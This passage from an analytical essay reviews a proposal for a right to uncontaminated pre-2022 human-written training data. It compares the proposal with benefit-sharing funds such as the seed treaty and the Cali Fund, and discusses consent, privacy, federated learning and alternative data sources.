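This can make the model worse. OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, cites an experiment with handwritten digits. Federated learning did not reduce accuracy when every holder had a similar mix of data. When the mixes differed, accuracy fell from 98.69% to 96.29%, so the model made nearly three times as many errors. Reading digits is much simpler than writing prose, but forum posts also differ a good deal from private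 e-mails.

The start-up then has to pay, but the authors describe two prices without explaining how they relate. Under the duty to share, compensation is based on reasonable costs, while the fee to the global fund may depend on how important the training is for later commercial use. At the seed treaty's 0.5% rate, a start-up with annual sales of €2 million would pay €10,000 a year, and an incumbent with sales of €20 billion would pay €100 million. A cost-based fee could be the same for both. Non-commercial researchers might pay nothing.

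The fund keeps enough to run the system and may pass some of the rest to the "main contributors to the datasets". If these are the people who wrote the messages, they won't get much, since the start-up's €10,000 split among ten million writers is a tenth of a cent each. If they are the companies that stored the messages, newcomers will be paying incumbents.

### Has benefit sharing worked?

Benefit sharing has raised little money so far. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), in a blog post for the law firm Covington, counted the payments that countries reported under the Nagoya Protocol. Of the 103 countries that submitted reports, 65 had a national law on benefit sharing and only 22 had received any money. Those 22 received about $50 million over an average of eight and a half years, or roughly $270,000 per country per year. The count leaves out other benefits, such as training and shared research.

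The seed treaty's fund has taken in almost $30 million since 2009, according to *Financial Resources of the Benefit-sharing Fund*, a web page of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). In a breakdown by FAO, payments from the people who use the seeds make up only 2.2% of contributions, while voluntary gifts from governments make up 90%.

Governments spent 12 years trying to improve the treaty's system but failed to agree on changes in November 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports disputes over the payment rates, the list of crops and the treatment of digital genetic data. Many developed countries didn't want the revised contract to cover such data because nobody had defined it, and "uncontaminated" text would be at least as hard to define.

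The closest parallel to training data is the Cali Fund, which began operating in 2025. It asks companies that profit from digital genetic data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover. Its designers said it might raise a billion dollars a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Payment is voluntary, and one expert told AFP, the news agency that wrote the story, that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. A draft decision for that month's UN summit, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the rates and set up a working group.

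Burden and colleagues' fund could do better, because the trustee could demand payment before giving access, whereas companies can download genetic data from public databases without paying. But developers can also download much of the old web without paying, so the fund could only charge for data they can't get elsewhere, such as private archives, which are also the hardest to share safely.

The seed treaty is also meant to keep seeds moving between breeders, which the payment figures don't measure. A data trustee could likewise benefit newcomers even if it never made much money, as long as governments were willing to fund it.

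### Whose right is it?

The Digest article has a "right to uncontaminated human-generated data" in its title but doesn't define it. The five measures suggest that developers with a demonstrable need could assert this right against firms with large clean datasets, and against the trustee once it was set up. The right would let developers train on the data, but not always receive a copy.

Most of the text, however, concerns duties and institutions. A duty to share gives the start-up a right in the usual legal sense only if it can enforce that duty. The authors don't say whether it could sue a provider that refused or would have to wait for a regulator to act. They also want the trustee to set data aside for future generations, who can't yet apply for it, and this supports a public archive more than an individual right.

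*The Right to Process Data for Machine Learning Purposes in the EU* (Kop, 2020), an earlier article in the same Digest, concerns a different right. Kop links it to usufruct, the old civil-law right to use another person's property and keep what it yields. Permission to process data doesn't help a start-up that doesn't have the data, so Burden and colleagues need a rule that makes someone else provide it.

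*Principles for a Data Economy*, a draft by the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, distinguishes two kinds of data rights. People who helped generate data may have rights to access it, correct it or share in the profits. Other rights serve the public interest and can require whoever controls the data to give others access. The right in the Digest's title is of the second kind. The people who wrote the data might also have rights of the first kind, but Podszun and his co-authors say little about what they could claim.

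### Hackers, governments and people who never agreed

Burden and colleagues raise several objections to their own scheme. They note that a huge central store of human writing is a danger to privacy, unlike low-background steel, which lies harmlessly on the seabed. Hackers could break into the store, or someone could leak or deliberately contaminate the data. The trustee may also have to stay trustworthy for decades, so it needs enough money, political independence and outside scrutiny.

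Deliberate contamination would be especially harmful because every developer that relied on the store would train on the same bad data. The trustee could publish a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal any later change, but this wouldn't help if the file was already bad when it arrived. Several competing datasets, which the authors prefer, would limit the damage from one corrupted store but give hackers more places to find the same private messages.

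Federated learning avoids some of these risks. But once a developer has a copy of the data, the holder can't control what happens to it, which OpenMined calls the copy problem. A trustee could forbid further use in its contract, but it could act only after discovering a breach.

The authors don't discuss whether the people whose writing is shared agree to it. Under their scheme, a person's old messages could be used to train the models of companies she has never heard of, and none of the five measures lets her refuse. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, an article on the Texas Law Review's website, notes that platforms already license their users' posts to AI firms or train on them. The terms and conditions that people accept when they join a platform offer little protection. The OECD's *From co-generated data to generative AI* (2024) says these terms have documented failures and finds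 significant gaps in the rights of communities whose data goes into AI.

There is some evidence that people mind. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who work on AI in universities or industry whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the AI practitioners. The respondents came from university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most were European, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large. Since the question was about public data, people would probably object even more to the use of their private e-mails.

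### Other ways to get clean data

Newcomers can already get a lot of old text without a trustee. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds about 450 terabytes by OpenMined's figures, while the text that trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models takes up about 90 terabytes. Much of the archive is poor material, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Common Crawl doesn't filter for quality, copyright or personal information. Developers have to clean the text themselves and accept the legal risk. A trustee could save them that work even if it obtained no private messages.

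Printed books are another source. Loakman and Lin mention that Anthropic bought them, cut them up and scanned them. In June 2025 an American judge held that training on books the company had purchased was fair use and so needed no licence, but he didn't extend this to its pirated copies. If other courts agree, a newcomer in the United States can buy text from before 2022 in second-hand bookshops, though scanning millions of books is expensive.

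Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, had already proposed a public body to hold training data, but for a different purpose. Their national data trust would collect web text and human feedback and license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue, which would support artists and others whose work AI uses or replaces. They argue that one person who withholds her data has no bargaining power, because a few data points hardly affect a model, but that a trust controlling most of the data could set conditions. The trust would try to make developers use only its data and check that they did. This would restrict access for everyone, including newcomers, whereas Burden and colleagues' trustee would widen it.

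OpenMined would let data holders keep their data and decide how it is used. A model would learn common patterns, such as grammar, in the usual way, but would look up facts specific to one source in a database that the source's owner controls. The owner could refuse certain uses and withdraw the data later, which is hardly possible once a model has been trained on it. This would suit a hospital or a publisher, and it avoids a central store. But the design rests on three assumptions that OpenMined says still need testing, and an incumbent that didn't want to help a newcomer could switch off access.

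The licensing debate of 2026 is partly about how to keep people writing. In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) model a market in which one AI firm buys content from many creators and sets the price. Work on the same subject overlaps, so a creator who sells hers also gives the firm part of what the others have to sell, which lowers the price. In their basic model, the AI's output is half as precise as would be best for society, even when creators have full property rights and bargaining costs nothing.

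They propose an intermediary that bargains for creators collectively, as music-licensing bodies do. AI firms would pay a small fee for each amount of data and a high fixed fee for access. Each creator would then receive

payment = (1 − τ) × R + γ × σ × C

where *R* is what the AI firm's use of her work earns, τ is the share the intermediary keeps back, σ is a score for originality, *C* is what the work cost to produce and γ sets the size of the bonus for originality.

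For example, suppose two writers each spend €500 on a work. One work is popular, earns €1,000 and has an originality score of 0.1. The other is unusual, earns €100 and has a score of 0.9. If τ is 20% and γ is 0.44, the intermediary pays the first writer €822 and the second €278, which rewards the second for writing something unusual.

Burden and colleagues' scheme has no such bonus, and pre-2022 data already exists, so paying for it can't encourage anyone to write it. But a high fixed fee is the sort of barrier Burden and colleagues want to remove, so newcomers might need a discount. Farboodi and colleagues call their design tentative. It assumes the intermediary knows everything relevant about the creators, and it would require someone to score the originality of millions of texts.

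### Reception

Landymore's June 2025 Futurism article on the paper quotes remarks that Chiodo and Podszun had made to another news site, mostly about the steel comparison and regulation. Chiodo called the sinking of the German fleet the "greatest contribution to nuclear medicine in the world". He thought rules such as labels for AI content could help clean up the web but would be hard to enforce. Podszun said governments were "shying away a bit from regulation" because they wanted to be innovative, and that this was typical of the first phase of any new technology.

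In the headline, ChatGPT's pollution of the internet is already "hobbling" future AI, a stronger claim than any in the Digest article. Landymore mentions the authors' worry about competition, but not the trustee, the global fund or the plan to open up platforms.

Scholars and policymakers seem to have paid the paper little attention. A few searches for its title and authors turned up no academic citations or replies and no policy documents that use it, but such searches can easily miss a footnote in a law journal or a book.
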